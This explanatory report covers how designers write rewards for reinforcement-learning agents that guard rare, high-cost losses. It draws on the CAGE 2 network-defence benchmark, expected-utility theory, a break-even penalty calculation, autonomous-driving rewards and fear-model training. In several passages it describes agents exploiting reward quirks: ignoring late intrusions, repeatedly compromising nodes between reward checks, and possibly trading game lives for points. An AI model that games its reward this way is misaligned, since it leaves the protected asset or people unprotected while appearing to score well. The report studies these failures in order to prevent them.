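# Representing rare catastrophic losses in the rewards of asset-protection agents

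## What an asset-protection agent is, and how its reward is written

An asset-protection agent is a learned controller whose main task is to prevent the loss of something valuable, such as a server that a factory cannot run without. Its designers train it by reinforcement learning instead of writing its rules by hand. The agent tries out actions, usually in a simulation, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. The designers choose how the rewards are calculated, and must use them to express what they want protected and how much it matters. This is difficult when the loss they fear most happens once in thousands of runs and is far larger than any loss in the other runs.

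Network defence offers a well-studied case. On 1 April 2022, defence researchers released the second Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation challenge (CAGE 2). In its *Call for Submissions* (2022), the CAGE working group of TTCP (The Technical Cooperation Program, a defence-research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) invited outside teams to build programs that could defend a simulated computer network on their own. The competition closed that July, but researchers kept using the simulation. In *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, Le and Stadler (2025) describe it as the most popular benchmark for defender strategies and count more than 35 methods built for it.

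### The network and its attackers

The simulated network belongs to a factory and is divided by firewalls into three sections, called subnets. The user subnet has five ordinary machines, the enterprise subnet has three servers that support them, and the operational subnet has three hosts and the operational server. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, explain that the firewalls block any direct move from the user machines to the operational subnet, so an attacker has to go through the enterprise servers. Manufacturing depends on the operational server. It is the network's critical node, meaning that its loss does far more harm than the loss of any other part.

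*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes a scenario in which the attacker begins every run with root access (full administrative control) on one user machine. The defender can never evict it from that machine. To take another machine, the attacker must discover it, find out which services it runs, exploit a weakness in one of them, and then escalate its access to root. Once the attacker has root on the operational server, it can disrupt the server's work, and it can do so again on the next step.

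Two scripted attackers follow this sequence in different ways. B-line starts with the network layout and heads for the operational server by nearly the shortest route. Meander starts without the layout and tries to take every machine in one subnet before moving on to the next. Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, recorded the first four steps of each and found that they already differed, with B-line searching depth-first and Meander breadth-first. A third script, Sleep, does nothing, which lets the organisers check whether a defender can recognise that no attack is under way.

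On each step the defender picks one of 145 actions. It can monitor the network, analyse one machine, or set up decoy services that waste the attacker's time and reveal its presence. It can also remove an attacker who has not yet gained root access, but only a full restoration of the machine removes one who has. Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024) note in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* that restoring a machine temporarily disrupts the service it provides. The defender therefore has to weigh service to legitimate users against the harm from attacks. It observes only a string of 52 bits, four for each machine, which records signs of the attacker's activity but can miss some of it.

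### What each event costs

The organisers turned this situation into four penalties.

| Event | Penalty | How often it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker has root on a user machine or operational host | 0.1 | Every step, for each machine except the entry machine |
| Attacker has root on a server | 1 | Every step, for each server |
| Defender restores a machine | 1 | Each restoration |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | 10 | Each step on which it succeeds |

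Kiely and colleagues write the same thing as a formula for the defender's reward on a single step:

R = −0.1(h − 1) − s − r − 10d

Here the attacker has root on h hosts and s servers; r is 1 if the defender restores a machine on that step and d is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server, and each is otherwise 0. Because of the "− 1", the defender loses no points for the entry machine. Suppose the attacker has root on the entry machine, two more user machines and one enterprise server, and the defender uses the step to restore some other machine. The defender then loses 0.2 + 1 + 1 = 2.2 points. The best possible score for a whole run is zero.

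Foley and colleagues give the same four figures, as does *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2025). Accounts differ on what counts as a breach. The organisers' formula applies a penalty only for root access, whereas the formal model that Le and Stadler built from the documentation and source code applies one for a machine as soon as the attacker has any access to it. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found in *CybORG++* that only some kinds of exploit reliably triggered the penalty in the original simulation. They released a corrected version and a faster reimplementation, MiniCAGE.

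The penalties also set exchange rates between events and actions. One disruption of the operational server carries the same penalty as ten restorations, ten steps with the attacker on one enterprise server, or 100 steps with the attacker on a single user machine. A factory manager might not accept those trades. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, warn that reward functions of this kind draw potentially arbitrary equivalences between network states and actions, and that these equivalences get harder to manage as the task grows.

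### From penalties to a goal

An episode is one complete run of the task, which in CAGE 2 lasts 30, 50 or 100 steps. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation, and training adjusts this rule. The reward is the number the agent receives after a step, and a penalty is a negative reward.

The return adds up the rewards of one episode:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹R_T

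T is the number of steps, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 1, every step counts in full. Le and Stadler use this value to state the CAGE 2 objective, and it matches the challenge's own scoring, which is a plain sum. Researchers often train with a slightly lower value, such as the 0.99 that Bates and colleagues used in their 2026 experiments. At 0.99, an agent at the first step counts a penalty of 10 on the hundredth step as only about 3.7. An attacker needs time to reach the critical node, so discounting reduces the weight of the loss that the designers care about most.

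A policy's return varies from episode to episode because exploits and defences can fail at random and the attackers' scripts are partly random. The expected return is the average return over all the episodes a policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. The standard goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return. A simulation this large has too many possible episodes to list, so researchers estimate the average from a sample. Kiely and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes for every combination of defender, attacker and episode length.

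Rewards can also be sparse, meaning zero on most steps, or dense, meaning they give a signal on most steps. Bates and colleagues called the CAGE 2 penalties sparse in 2023, by contrast with games that regularly reward a player for progress. In 2026 the same three researchers classed the standard CAGE 2 reward as dense and compared it with an alternative that gives −1 when the attacker disrupts the operational server and nothing otherwise. Both labels are defensible, because the frequency of the signal depends on how well the defender plays. A weak defender leaves the attacker on several machines and is penalised on every step. A defender that confines the attacker to the entry machine without using restorations receives zero on almost every step.

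### A lean policy and a guarded policy

CAGE 2 shows how designers write a reward, but its worst event is rather mild. A catastrophic loss here means a rare event whose harm far exceeds the ordinary gains and losses of an episode. The penalty for a disruption is 10 points, while one of the stronger entries that Kiely and colleagues evaluated lost about 14 points in an average 100-step episode against B-line, so a single disruption would not stand out much. The total becomes alarming only if the attacker keeps the server down for many steps.

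Suppose that an agent guards one critical node and its designers must choose between two policies. The lean policy seldom takes machines offline to restore them and lets users keep working. It earns 10 points per episode and has a 0.001 probability of losing the node in each episode. The guarded policy restores machines on weaker evidence and interrupts more users. It earns 9 points per episode and has a 0.0001 probability of losing the node. Under either policy, losing the node subtracts L points from that episode's return.

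| | Earnings per episode | Probability of losing the node | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean policy | 10 | 0.001 | 10 − 0.001L |
| Guarded policy | 9 | 0.0001 | 9 − 0.0001L |

The earnings are positive, unlike the scores in CAGE 2, only to make them easier to read. Adding the same constant to every episode's return doesn't change how the policies rank.

Which policy is better depends on L, and the simulation does not include a value for it. Watching the policies run does not help much either, because the lean one finishes a point ahead in nearly every episode. Even a test of 1,000 episodes, the number the CAGE 2 organisers used, has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no losses under the lean policy and about a 90 per cent chance under the guarded one. A designer could easily test both policies, see no losses from either, and choose the lean one for its higher score, even though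 it loses the node ten times as often.

### Where the translation can fail

The designer has to turn the instruction "do not lose this node" into a quantity that an algorithm can maximise. If the quantity captures the instruction poorly, training can produce an agent that scores well but fails to protect the node.

In CAGE 2, the defender loses 1 point for restoring a user machine and 0.1 points for each step the attacker stays on it. With fewer than ten steps left, the defender therefore scores higher by ignoring the break-in, provided the attacker gets no further before the end. This is a sound choice in a game that stops at step 100, but a bad one in a factory, where the attacker would still be there afterwards. No single penalty looks wrong, because the fault comes from combining the penalties with an artificial ending.

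Yawning Titan is another simulation for training network defenders. In the part of its reward function that Bates and colleagues reproduced in 2026, the defender gains half a point for doing nothing, loses one point for restoring a node, and loses ten for isolating one. It is penalised for compromised nodes only when the attacker holds more than 30 per cent of the network. Under these terms alone, a defender facing a small, stable intrusion scores highest by doing nothing. The full function has other terms that may weaken this incentive. Bates and colleagues could find no clear justification for the sizes of the rewards and penalties.

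The timing of the reward calculation can also hide a loss. The attacker and defender take turns within each step, and the simulation calculates the reward at the end. If the attacker compromises a node and the defender restores it before the step ends, the calculation treats the node as safe for the whole step. The attacker can therefore compromise nodes repeatedly without any of them counting against the agent.

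Some designers have tied penalties more closely to what they value. In the CAGE series' fourth challenge, according to the project page *cage challenge 4*, the defenders lose reward when simulated users cannot do their work, and they lose more in mission-critical zones while the mission is active. This measures interrupted service directly, whether an attacker or a defender's unnecessary restoration caused it. But someone still has to decide how many interrupted users equal one failed mission and how large the penalty for a rare disaster should be.

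Designers have four broad ways to deal with that disaster. They can keep expected return as the goal and raise L until the guarded policy has the higher expected return. They can put more losses into the training data, on the view that an agent learns little from a penalty it almost never meets, however large. They can judge the agent by its worst outcomes, using an objective such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages the returns of only the worst fraction of episodes. Or they can replace the penalty with a limit on the risk of loss and let the agent maximize its return within that limit.

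## Position one: a large enough penalty is sufficient

The simplest way to deal with a rare disaster is to give the agent a penalty equal to the harm the disaster does. If losing the critical node would do 2,000 points' worth of harm, the designers set the penalty L to 2,000 and train the agent to maximise expected return as usual. A loss that happens once in 1,000 episodes then takes an average of 2 points off every episode, the same as a certain penalty of 2 points. Supporters of this view think rarity needs no special treatment, because expected return already weights each harm by its probability. If the agent neglects the node, then in their view the penalty was too small and the designers should increase it.

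The approach is also easy to adopt, because designers can keep their existing training algorithm and change only the size of the penalty. Anyone who thinks the agent takes too many risks can look at the penalty and argue for a larger one.

### Putting aversion to risk into the numbers

People do not usually judge risks by averages. A factory owner might pay $3,000 a year to remove a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of losing $2 million, even though the loss averages only $2,000 a year. An agent that maximised average profit would turn the deal down.

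In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how an average can still describe the owner's choice. They considered someone choosing between gambles, where a gamble is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In the usual modern statement, the person's preferences have to meet four conditions, or axioms:

- **Completeness:** given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
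- **Transitivity:** someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, there is some probability p at which the person is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives C with probability p and A otherwise.
- **Independence:** if the person prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same chance of the same third outcome does not change the preference.

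Anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as though they gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and picked the gamble with the highest expected utility.

Utility need not be proportional to money. Losing $2 million might close the factory, so the owner might regard it as 4,000 times as bad as losing $1,000, even though it is only 2,000 times as large in dollars. A 1-in-1,000 chance of that loss is then about as bad as losing $4,000 for certain, so it makes sense to pay $3,000 to remove the risk. The owner is averse to risk in dollars but still maximises average utility.

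Designers of an asset-protection agent should therefore build caution into L, setting it by how bad the loss would be for the people who bear it, which may be far worse than the repair bill suggests. The best argument for keeping expected return as the objective is that if L already includes their aversion to the loss, an objective that gives bad outcomes extra weight counts that aversion twice.

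The continuity axiom also suggests how to find L. The designers can compare a guaranteed 9-point episode with a gamble that pays 10 points but has a small probability q of losing the node. They are indifferent when 9 = 10 − qL, which gives L = 1/q. If they would accept a risk of up to 1 in 2,000 for the extra point, L is 2,000. Getting a reliable answer is difficult. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that people struggle to score outcomes in ways consistent with utility theory, though they can often easily say which of two outcomes is worse.

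No finite L can represent the view that no gain justifies any chance of losing the node, a view that rejects continuity. But a factory that connects the node to a network has already accepted some chance of losing it. A more technical worry is that the theorem concerns complete outcomes, while an agent's return adds up rewards step by step. Separate proofs are needed to establish which preferences such a sum can express.

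### The break-even penalty

Setting the expected returns of the lean and guarded policies equal gives

10 − 0.001L = 9 − 0.0001L

1 = 0.0009L

L = 1 / 0.0009 ≈ 1,111

This is the break-even penalty, at which an agent maximising expected return is indifferent between the two policies. For any riskier and safer policy, the formula is

break-even penalty = earnings given up by choosing the safer policy / reduction in the probability of loss

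When L = 1,000, the lean policy scores 9.0 and the guarded policy 8.9. When L is raised to 2,000, the scores fall to 8.0 and 8.8, so the guarded policy is better. A penalty of 1,000 is therefore too small to make the agent choose the guarded policy, though it might look severe to a designer because it is 100 times what the lean policy earns in an episode.

The break-even penalty depends on the difference between the two probabilities, not their ratio. Suppose both policies became ten times safer, with loss probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.00001. The guarded policy would still lose the node a tenth as often as the lean policy, but the break-even penalty would rise to about 11,111. An agent with L = 2,000 would go back to the lean policy. If 2,000 accurately reflects how bad the loss is, that is the right decision, because the reduction in risk is too small to justify giving up a point per episode.

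An error in the probabilities can also change which policy the penalty selects, even if the designers know the exact cost of a loss. If the lean policy's true loss probability is 0.0005, half the designers' estimate, the break-even penalty is 2,500, so L = 2,000 again favours the lean policy.

Discounting also raises the break-even penalty. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, the earnings arrive evenly, and any loss comes on the last step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the guarded policy's lost earnings shrink to about 0.63 points, but the penalty shrinks to 37 per cent of its size, so the break-even penalty rises to about 1,905. A designer who chose L = 1,500 after calculating without discounting would get the lean policy, with no obvious sign of a mistake.

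### What triggers the charge

The worked example has one loss and one penalty. In a real simulation, the designers also have to decide which event triggers the penalty, whether it repeats, and whether the episode continues afterwards.

CAGE 2 subtracts 10 points for each step the operational server is down, so the total penalty for a 20-step outage is 200 points. An agent that has lost the server therefore still has a reason to recover it quickly. This suits harm that grows with time, such as halted production. It suits a wrecked machine or a stolen design less well, because all the damage happens at once and the agent loses only 10 points.

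A one-off penalty puts most of the incentive on avoiding the first loss. *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward that Collyer and colleagues used in 2022 in the Yawning Titan simulation. On each step, the defender earned the fraction of nodes free of the attacker. It lost 100 points if the attacker compromised a high-value node and gained 100 for reaching the last step. A compromise of the high-value node also ended the episode, so the defender lost well over 100 points in total. In a 100-step episode, a compromise halfway through would bring the penalty and forfeit both the final bonus and up to 50 points of later rewards, for a total loss of up to 250. The total would be nearly 300 for a compromise near the start and about 200 for one near the end. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to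 prevent or delay the first loss, but it never practises recovering from one.

Under those numbers, keeping another tenth of the nodes clean for 100 steps is worth 10 points. If losing the high-value node lowers the total reward by 250 points, an agent would accept up to four percentage points of extra risk of losing it to gain those 10 points. Symes Thompson and colleagues dropped both 100-point terms for their own experiments, which had no high-value nodes and always ran for 100 steps. The remaining reward counted every node equally.

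In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security*, Wilson, Menzies and colleagues (2024) score each episode more like a game. Their simulation, IPMSRL, models the system that controls a ship's machinery, including its propulsion and chilled-water plants. The defenders score +1 if they clear the network of infection and return every contained node to service within 50 steps. They score −1 if the attacker infects any critical infrastructure, and 0 if time runs out first. The penalty is the same whether one critical system is infected or several. A guaranteed draw is also worth the same as a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing, so an agent would accept almost a 50 per cent risk of losing a critical system for the chance to clean up the network, which few ship's captains would do.

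The full IPMSRL reward can include other terms, which change this calculation. Some penalise infections according to the importance of the node, with weights that Wilson and colleagues based on an analysis of how failures would affect such a system. Others penalise defensive actions, more heavily on badly infected nodes, which encourages the defenders to act early. Agents trained only on the penalties for the state of the network won almost every episode but took about 10 steps. Agents that also received the action penalties and the win-or-loss score took 3.18 steps. Wilson and colleagues called the slower agents lazy, since nothing in their reward encouraged them to improve once they could win reliably.

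*NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) uses a much larger penalty, deducting 10,000 points from the defender when an attacker physically destroys a programmable logic controller, a small computer that runs industrial machinery. The penalty applies only in the industrial safety scenarios, where it outweighs nearly everything else in the return. Jankowski leaves training fully developed agents on all the scenarios to later work, so there is little evidence yet of how well an agent trained with this penalty would protect the controller.

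Another option is to penalize the steps that lead to a loss. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026) penalizes the defender for each successful action by the attacker, with a small penalty for reconnaissance and the largest for the final impact. It adds a separate penalty for needless disruption, such as isolating a clean machine, and rewards useful results, such as diverting the attacker into a decoy. The agent gets a warning long before the disaster. But reconnaissance does no damage in itself, and a bonus for trapping attackers could in principle give the agent a reason to prolong an attack. Knox and colleagues advise designers to keep such hints, known as reward shaping, separate from the measure of what they want.

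Even ending an episode after a loss can have odd effects. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a robot arm that must move around pillars. In early trials, a collision ended the episode, and the agent without an added safety term ended up colliding every time. The developers instead let the arm pass through the pillars and deducted 0.2 points for each step inside one. The early failure may have occurred because every step also carried a small penalty, which an agent could escape by crashing.

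### Checking a penalty against the risks it accepts

Designers can test a penalty by working out how much risk it would make acceptable. Knox and colleagues did this for self-driving cars, where the rare loss is a collision. They collected 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined 10 in depth, usually with help from the original researchers.

Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Most people would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten rewards they examined allowed the comparison, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return. The reward published with the CARLA driving simulator gave one point per metre and subtracted only 0.00002 points for complete collision damage. They estimated that a car that crashed after 500 metres would score about 501 points,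 while the parked car would score zero.

The other two rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before driving became worse than staying parked. They used the continuity axiom:

return when parked = p × return for a successful drive + (1 − p) × return for a crash

One of the two rewards came from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing junctions. It subtracted 0.01 points per step and 10 for a collision, and added 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues estimated returns of 0.8 for a successful crossing, −1 for staying parked until time ran out, and −10.1 for a crash halfway. With these returns, trying to cross scores the same on average as staying parked when the probability of success is 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.835, which is roughly five successful crossings for each crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so counting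 the half-crossing before the crash, a car that crashed about every 110 metres would score as well as one that never moved.

The remaining reward, from the LeTS-Drive system, had an indifference point of 1.02 km per collision. Knox and colleagues compared these values with estimates for American drivers based on police-reported collisions. Even under the LeTS-Drive reward, driving would be acceptable at 2,000 times the collision rate of a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. This implies that such a driver has a collision roughly every 2,000 km. For the junction reward's indifference point to match that rate, its collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000.

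The comparison is rough because Knox and colleagues had to assume some speeds and distances, one of the nine tasks was a racing game, and a junction is more dangerous than an average stretch of road. These problems could shift the results considerably, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of thousands.

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. The penalties are therefore better read as training settings than as the researchers' opinions about how bad a crash is. The von Neumann–Morgenstern argument supports a penalty that measures the harm, but not one that happened to produce good behaviour in a particular simulator.

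Later work has not settled the matter. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists collision penalties among the most common reward terms. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, note that many of these penalties are the same for a minor bump and for hitting a pedestrian at speed, and that a hand-set value means little unless one knows the size of the other rewards. They did not calculate indifference points themselves. The only method they found for validating driving rewards was Knox and colleagues' set of manual checks.

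Recent rewards still produce some surprising results under those checks. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a simulated car gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision, after which it can keep driving. A car that collides once and still arrives finishes with 0.25 points, more than a car that stays where it is. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) sets a penalty of 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The penalty for leaving the road is also 15, and the reward for arriving is 25. Counting only these end-of-trip rewards, the reward for one arrival is larger than the penalty for hitting one pedestrian.

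The same check works for the critical node. Suppose switching it off earns nothing but removes all risk. With L = 2,000 and earnings of 10 points per episode, keeping the node running is worthwhile as long as the agent loses it less than once in 200 episodes. Designers who find that rate too high should raise L, even though 2,000 is already enough to select the guarded policy over the lean one.

### Money as a common unit

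Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of a driving reward in money, so that designers can add the parts without inventing weights. The reward would estimate the change in net profit for everyone affected, using people's willingness to pay to value harms that have no market price. Governments already value deaths this way. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure based on the value of small reductions in the risk of death.

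A factory has better data than most organizations for setting the penalty, because it can estimate the cost of an hour's lost production, the staff time that a restoration wastes and the price of replacing a damaged machine. If one point represents $100 of useful work and losing the node would cost $200,000, then the penalty L is 2,000 points. A manager could check that figure without knowing anything about reinforcement learning.

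But a dollar estimate of the loss does not account for the owner's aversion to risk. If losing $200,000 would bankrupt the company, L should be higher than 2,000, but the designers cannot tell how much higher from an accountant's estimate. The estimate is most useful as a starting point, which they can then adjust with the kind of gamble described earlier.

### The objection to exchange rates

Many researchers in network defence distrust putting different kinds of harm on a single scale. In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) warn that a reward can unintentionally treat very different events as equal, such as restoring a user's machine and restoring an operational server. Their advice comes from a November 2025 workshop of 25 specialists from universities, industry and government. CAGE 2 has this problem because it deducts one point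 for either restoration, although only restoring the server interrupts the factory's most important machine.

Hicks and colleagues recommend that designers justify each reward by the purpose of the defence and record the justification. They prefer sparse rewards, given only for a few states that match the goal and that the agent can realistically reach. Network defence suits this approach because an episode can start with a clean network, which is the state the agent is supposed to preserve. The advice comes from experienced practitioners, but some of them also co-wrote the earlier paper by Bates and colleagues, which made the same criticism of dense rewards, so the two papers are not independent.

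Defenders of the penalty reply that nobody can avoid setting exchange rates. The guarded policy gives up one point per episode to reduce the risk by 0.0009, so choosing it implicitly values the node at 1,111 points or more, and choosing the lean policy values it at 1,111 or less. A sparse reward sets exchange rates too. If the agent loses a point when the attacker disrupts the server and nothing else counts, the agent can interrupt users any number of times for the slightest gain in safety.

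The reply is right that every choice implicitly puts a value on the loss, and that it is better to state this value where other people can challenge it. But a long list of hand-set penalties is not necessarily a good way to state it. A reward with ten terms contains 45 pairs of events that the designers have implicitly traded against each other, and they are unlikely to have considered more than a few. The workshop's advice to use fewer terms and defend each one is compatible with setting a large, explicit penalty for losing the critical node.

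### When the penalty is too large

It may seem safest to set L as high as possible. The worked example shows the danger once switching the node off is an option:

| Penalty L | Lean policy | Guarded policy | Node switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 0 |
| 50,000 | −40 | 4 | 0 |
| 100,000 | −90 | −1 | 0 |

The guarded policy has the highest expected return only when L is between about 1,111 and 90,000. Above that, the agent does best to shut the node down. If the true loss is 100,000 points, this is correct, and the factory should not run the node under either policy. But if the true loss is 2,000 and the designers multiplied it by 50 to be safe, they have trained the agent to shut down a node that it should have kept running under the guarded policy.

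The upper limit exists only because the reward gives the running node some value. Without the 9 points for useful work, any positive penalty would make shutting down the best choice. Hicks and colleagues warn that agents trained without simulated users may defend a network well while badly disrupting its normal traffic. Jankowski's simulation therefore reports how much of the service stays available alongside the number of compromised machines, which shows when a defender keeps the attacker out by cutting off everyone else.

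A large penalty can also stop an agent from learning a good policy even when one exists. *Trajectory First* (2025) tested this with a robot that had to press a button. Under much larger collision penalties, an existing training method called Domino produced robots that avoided the button and earned almost no reward. A second method, which started the robots off with movements that already earned high rewards, still produced policies that pressed the button under the same penalties. Avoiding the button was therefore not the best policy available. Domino produced it because the robots' early, clumsy attempts were penalized so heavily.

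For driving, Knox and colleagues similarly suggest giving the agent a competent policy to start from, or beginning with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Either can prevent a large penalty from teaching the agent, early in training, to avoid driving. But the penalty affects training only in episodes where the loss occurs, and under the guarded policy that would be about one episode in 10,000.

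## Position two: the agent meets too few losses to learn from

An agent can learn the wrong behavior even when designers set the penalty L correctly, because it trains on only a sample of the episodes a policy could produce, and most samples contain no loss. People who hold this second position accept that the reward may be right and want to change the data the agent learns from.

During training, the agent usually runs a batch of episodes, then the algorithm adjusts the policy based on the returns, and the cycle repeats. With 100 episodes to a batch, about 90 per cent of the lean policy's batches contain no loss. In those batches the size of L has no effect on the returns, and the lean policy looks about a point better. When L is 2,000, a batch with one loss averages −10, far below the lean policy's true score of 8. These errors cancel out only over many batches.

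### How many episodes it takes

The standard deviation, written σ, measures how far a policy's returns typically fall from their average. For a policy that loses the node with probability p, it is

σ = L√(p(1 − p))

With L = 2,000, this comes to about 63 points for the lean policy and 20 for the guarded one, while their expected returns differ by only 0.8. If the designers run n episodes of each policy, the typical error in the difference they measure (the standard error) is

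√((σ²_lean + σ²_guarded) / n)

A common rule of thumb asks for a difference of at least two standard errors. For a gap of 0.8, that requires

n = 4 × (63.2² + 20²) / 0.8² ≈ 27,500 episodes of each policy

Even then, there is roughly a 2 per cent chance that the sample puts the two policies in the wrong order. A larger penalty reduces the number of episodes, but only up to a point:

| Penalty L | Gap in expected return | Standard deviation, lean policy | Episodes of each policy |
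|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.35 | 47 | 81,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.8 | 63 | 27,500 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 316 | 6,900 |
| 50,000 | 44 | 1,580 | 5,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 899 | 31,600 | 5,400 |

The number n falls at first because the point of earnings that the guarded policy gives up matters less and less. After that, the gap and the standard deviation grow together, and n never drops below about 5,400. Near the break-even penalty, where the two policies score almost the same, n grows without limit. Comparing two fixed policies is also easier than learning during training, when the policy keeps changing and evidence about an old version may not apply to the new one.

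Measuring the probability of loss is harder still. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the number of runs that plain sampling needs:

N > (1 − μ) / (μ × e²)

Here μ is the probability of failure and e is the relative error the designers will accept. An error of 10 per cent requires about 100,000 episodes for the lean policy and a million for the guarded one. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a Go2 robot controller that fails 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. Its developers would need about 2,800 runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see a hundred.

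All these figures assume that the learner treats each episode as a single number. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead updates its estimate for each state from its estimate for the next one. What it learns about a half-compromised network then carries over to every episode that passes through that state. According to *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, one form of TD learning can estimate rare events far more efficiently than whole-episode averages can. That result is for a fixed policy in a system with finitely many states, where the next state depends only on the current one. A network defender that observes 52 unreliable bits and keeps revising its policy is a harder case and may benefit less.

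### What deep learning adds

In a task with too many situations to list, a neural network has to estimate the return from each action. Training corrects the network in proportion to its error, and a rare catastrophic loss produces a very large error.

Even a learner that keeps one running estimate for each policy has this problem. Suppose it moves its estimate 1 per cent of the way towards each new return. The lean policy's estimate is 10 until the first loss, when a return of −1,990 lowers it to −10. It rises back above 9 after about 300 episodes. Losses come about 1,000 episodes apart, so the estimate is above 9 roughly three-quarters of the time. The guarded policy's estimate is usually close to 9, since its losses are rarer. The learner therefore ranks the wrong policy higher most of the time, and its estimate for that policy is far too low after each loss.

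In a neural network, correcting the estimate for one situation also disturbs the estimates for others, because they share weights. Smaller corrections make learning steadier but slower. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) had to start with a learning rate of about 0.00003 in a task whose rewards ranged from −10 million to 100,000.

Some deep learning programs, notably early ones for Atari games, avoid large errors by clipping each reward to the range −1 to 1. In CAGE 2, the penalty is 10 when the attacker disrupts the operational server and 1 when the defender restores a user machine. Clipping would make both penalties 1. In the worked example, it would cut L from 2,000 to 1. If the agent's earnings arrive in amounts too small for clipping to affect, the lean policy then beats the guarded one by almost one point. Raising L to 20,000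 would not change this, because L would still be clipped to 1.

Dividing every reward by the same constant is safer because it preserves the policies' ranking. But dividing by 2,000 shrinks a whole episode's earnings to 0.005 points, which may be too small for the network to learn from.

### Forgetting the danger

An agent can also learn to avoid a loss and then forget what it learned, because avoiding the loss leaves few examples of it in the training data. Many deep learning agents train on a replay buffer, a store of recent experience. A buffer of a million steps holds 10,000 episodes of 100 steps each. Under the guarded policy, those episodes contain one loss on average, with a 37 per cent chance of containing none.

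Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, showed the effect in a simple game. A player on a hill earns more the higher it stands but falls off if it goes too far. A standard deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, quickly learned to stay away from the edge. With further training, it began always moving uphill and fell again. A large penalty does not solve this, because it stops influencing the network once the falls have dropped out of the buffer of past experience used for training.

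Their remedy adds a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a catastrophe is only a few steps away. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the program stores the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier states of that episode as safe. It keeps the dangerous examples permanently, which is practical because there are so few, and trains the fear model on equal numbers of each. The agent then learns from a modified target:

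target = reward + best estimated value of the next state − λ × F(next state)

F is the fear model's estimate and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. The agent therefore loses reward for approaching a catastrophe as well as for reaching one.

This changes the objective, so Lipton and colleagues worked out how much ordinary return the agent could lose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in the danger zone at most a fraction ε of the time, an agent that learns the modified objective perfectly loses at most λε in average reward per step. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.5, the value used for Atari games, the limit is 0.005. With the same ε and λ = 40, the value used for the hill, the limit is 0.4, a large share of the maximum reward.

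The guarantee also depends on the best policy staying out of danger. A car can meet that condition by keeping away from a cliff. But in CAGE 2 the attacker starts inside the network and may head straight for the operational server, so even an excellent defender could spend much of an episode a few steps from a loss.

On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In a task that required balancing a pole on a cart, a warning five steps ahead sometimes came too late for the agent to recover, so Lipton and colleagues extended it to 20 steps. The Atari results varied. In *Asteroids*, the fear model raised the score and lowered the rate of lost lives. In *Seaquest*, it raised the score but left the number of deaths about the same, possibly because the agent had found a way to trade lives for points.

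Lipton and colleagues also tried training more often on stored catastrophes without a fear model, and this did no better than the standard agent. That result counts against the simplest version of position two, that the agent just needs to encounter more losses. However, a simulator can generate new losses that show how the agent's current policy would get into trouble, which replaying old losses does not do.

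### Making losses common in simulation

Importance sampling makes a rare event frequent in simulation and gives each occurrence less weight. If the event has a true probability p and the simulator produces it with probability q, the weight is p/q.

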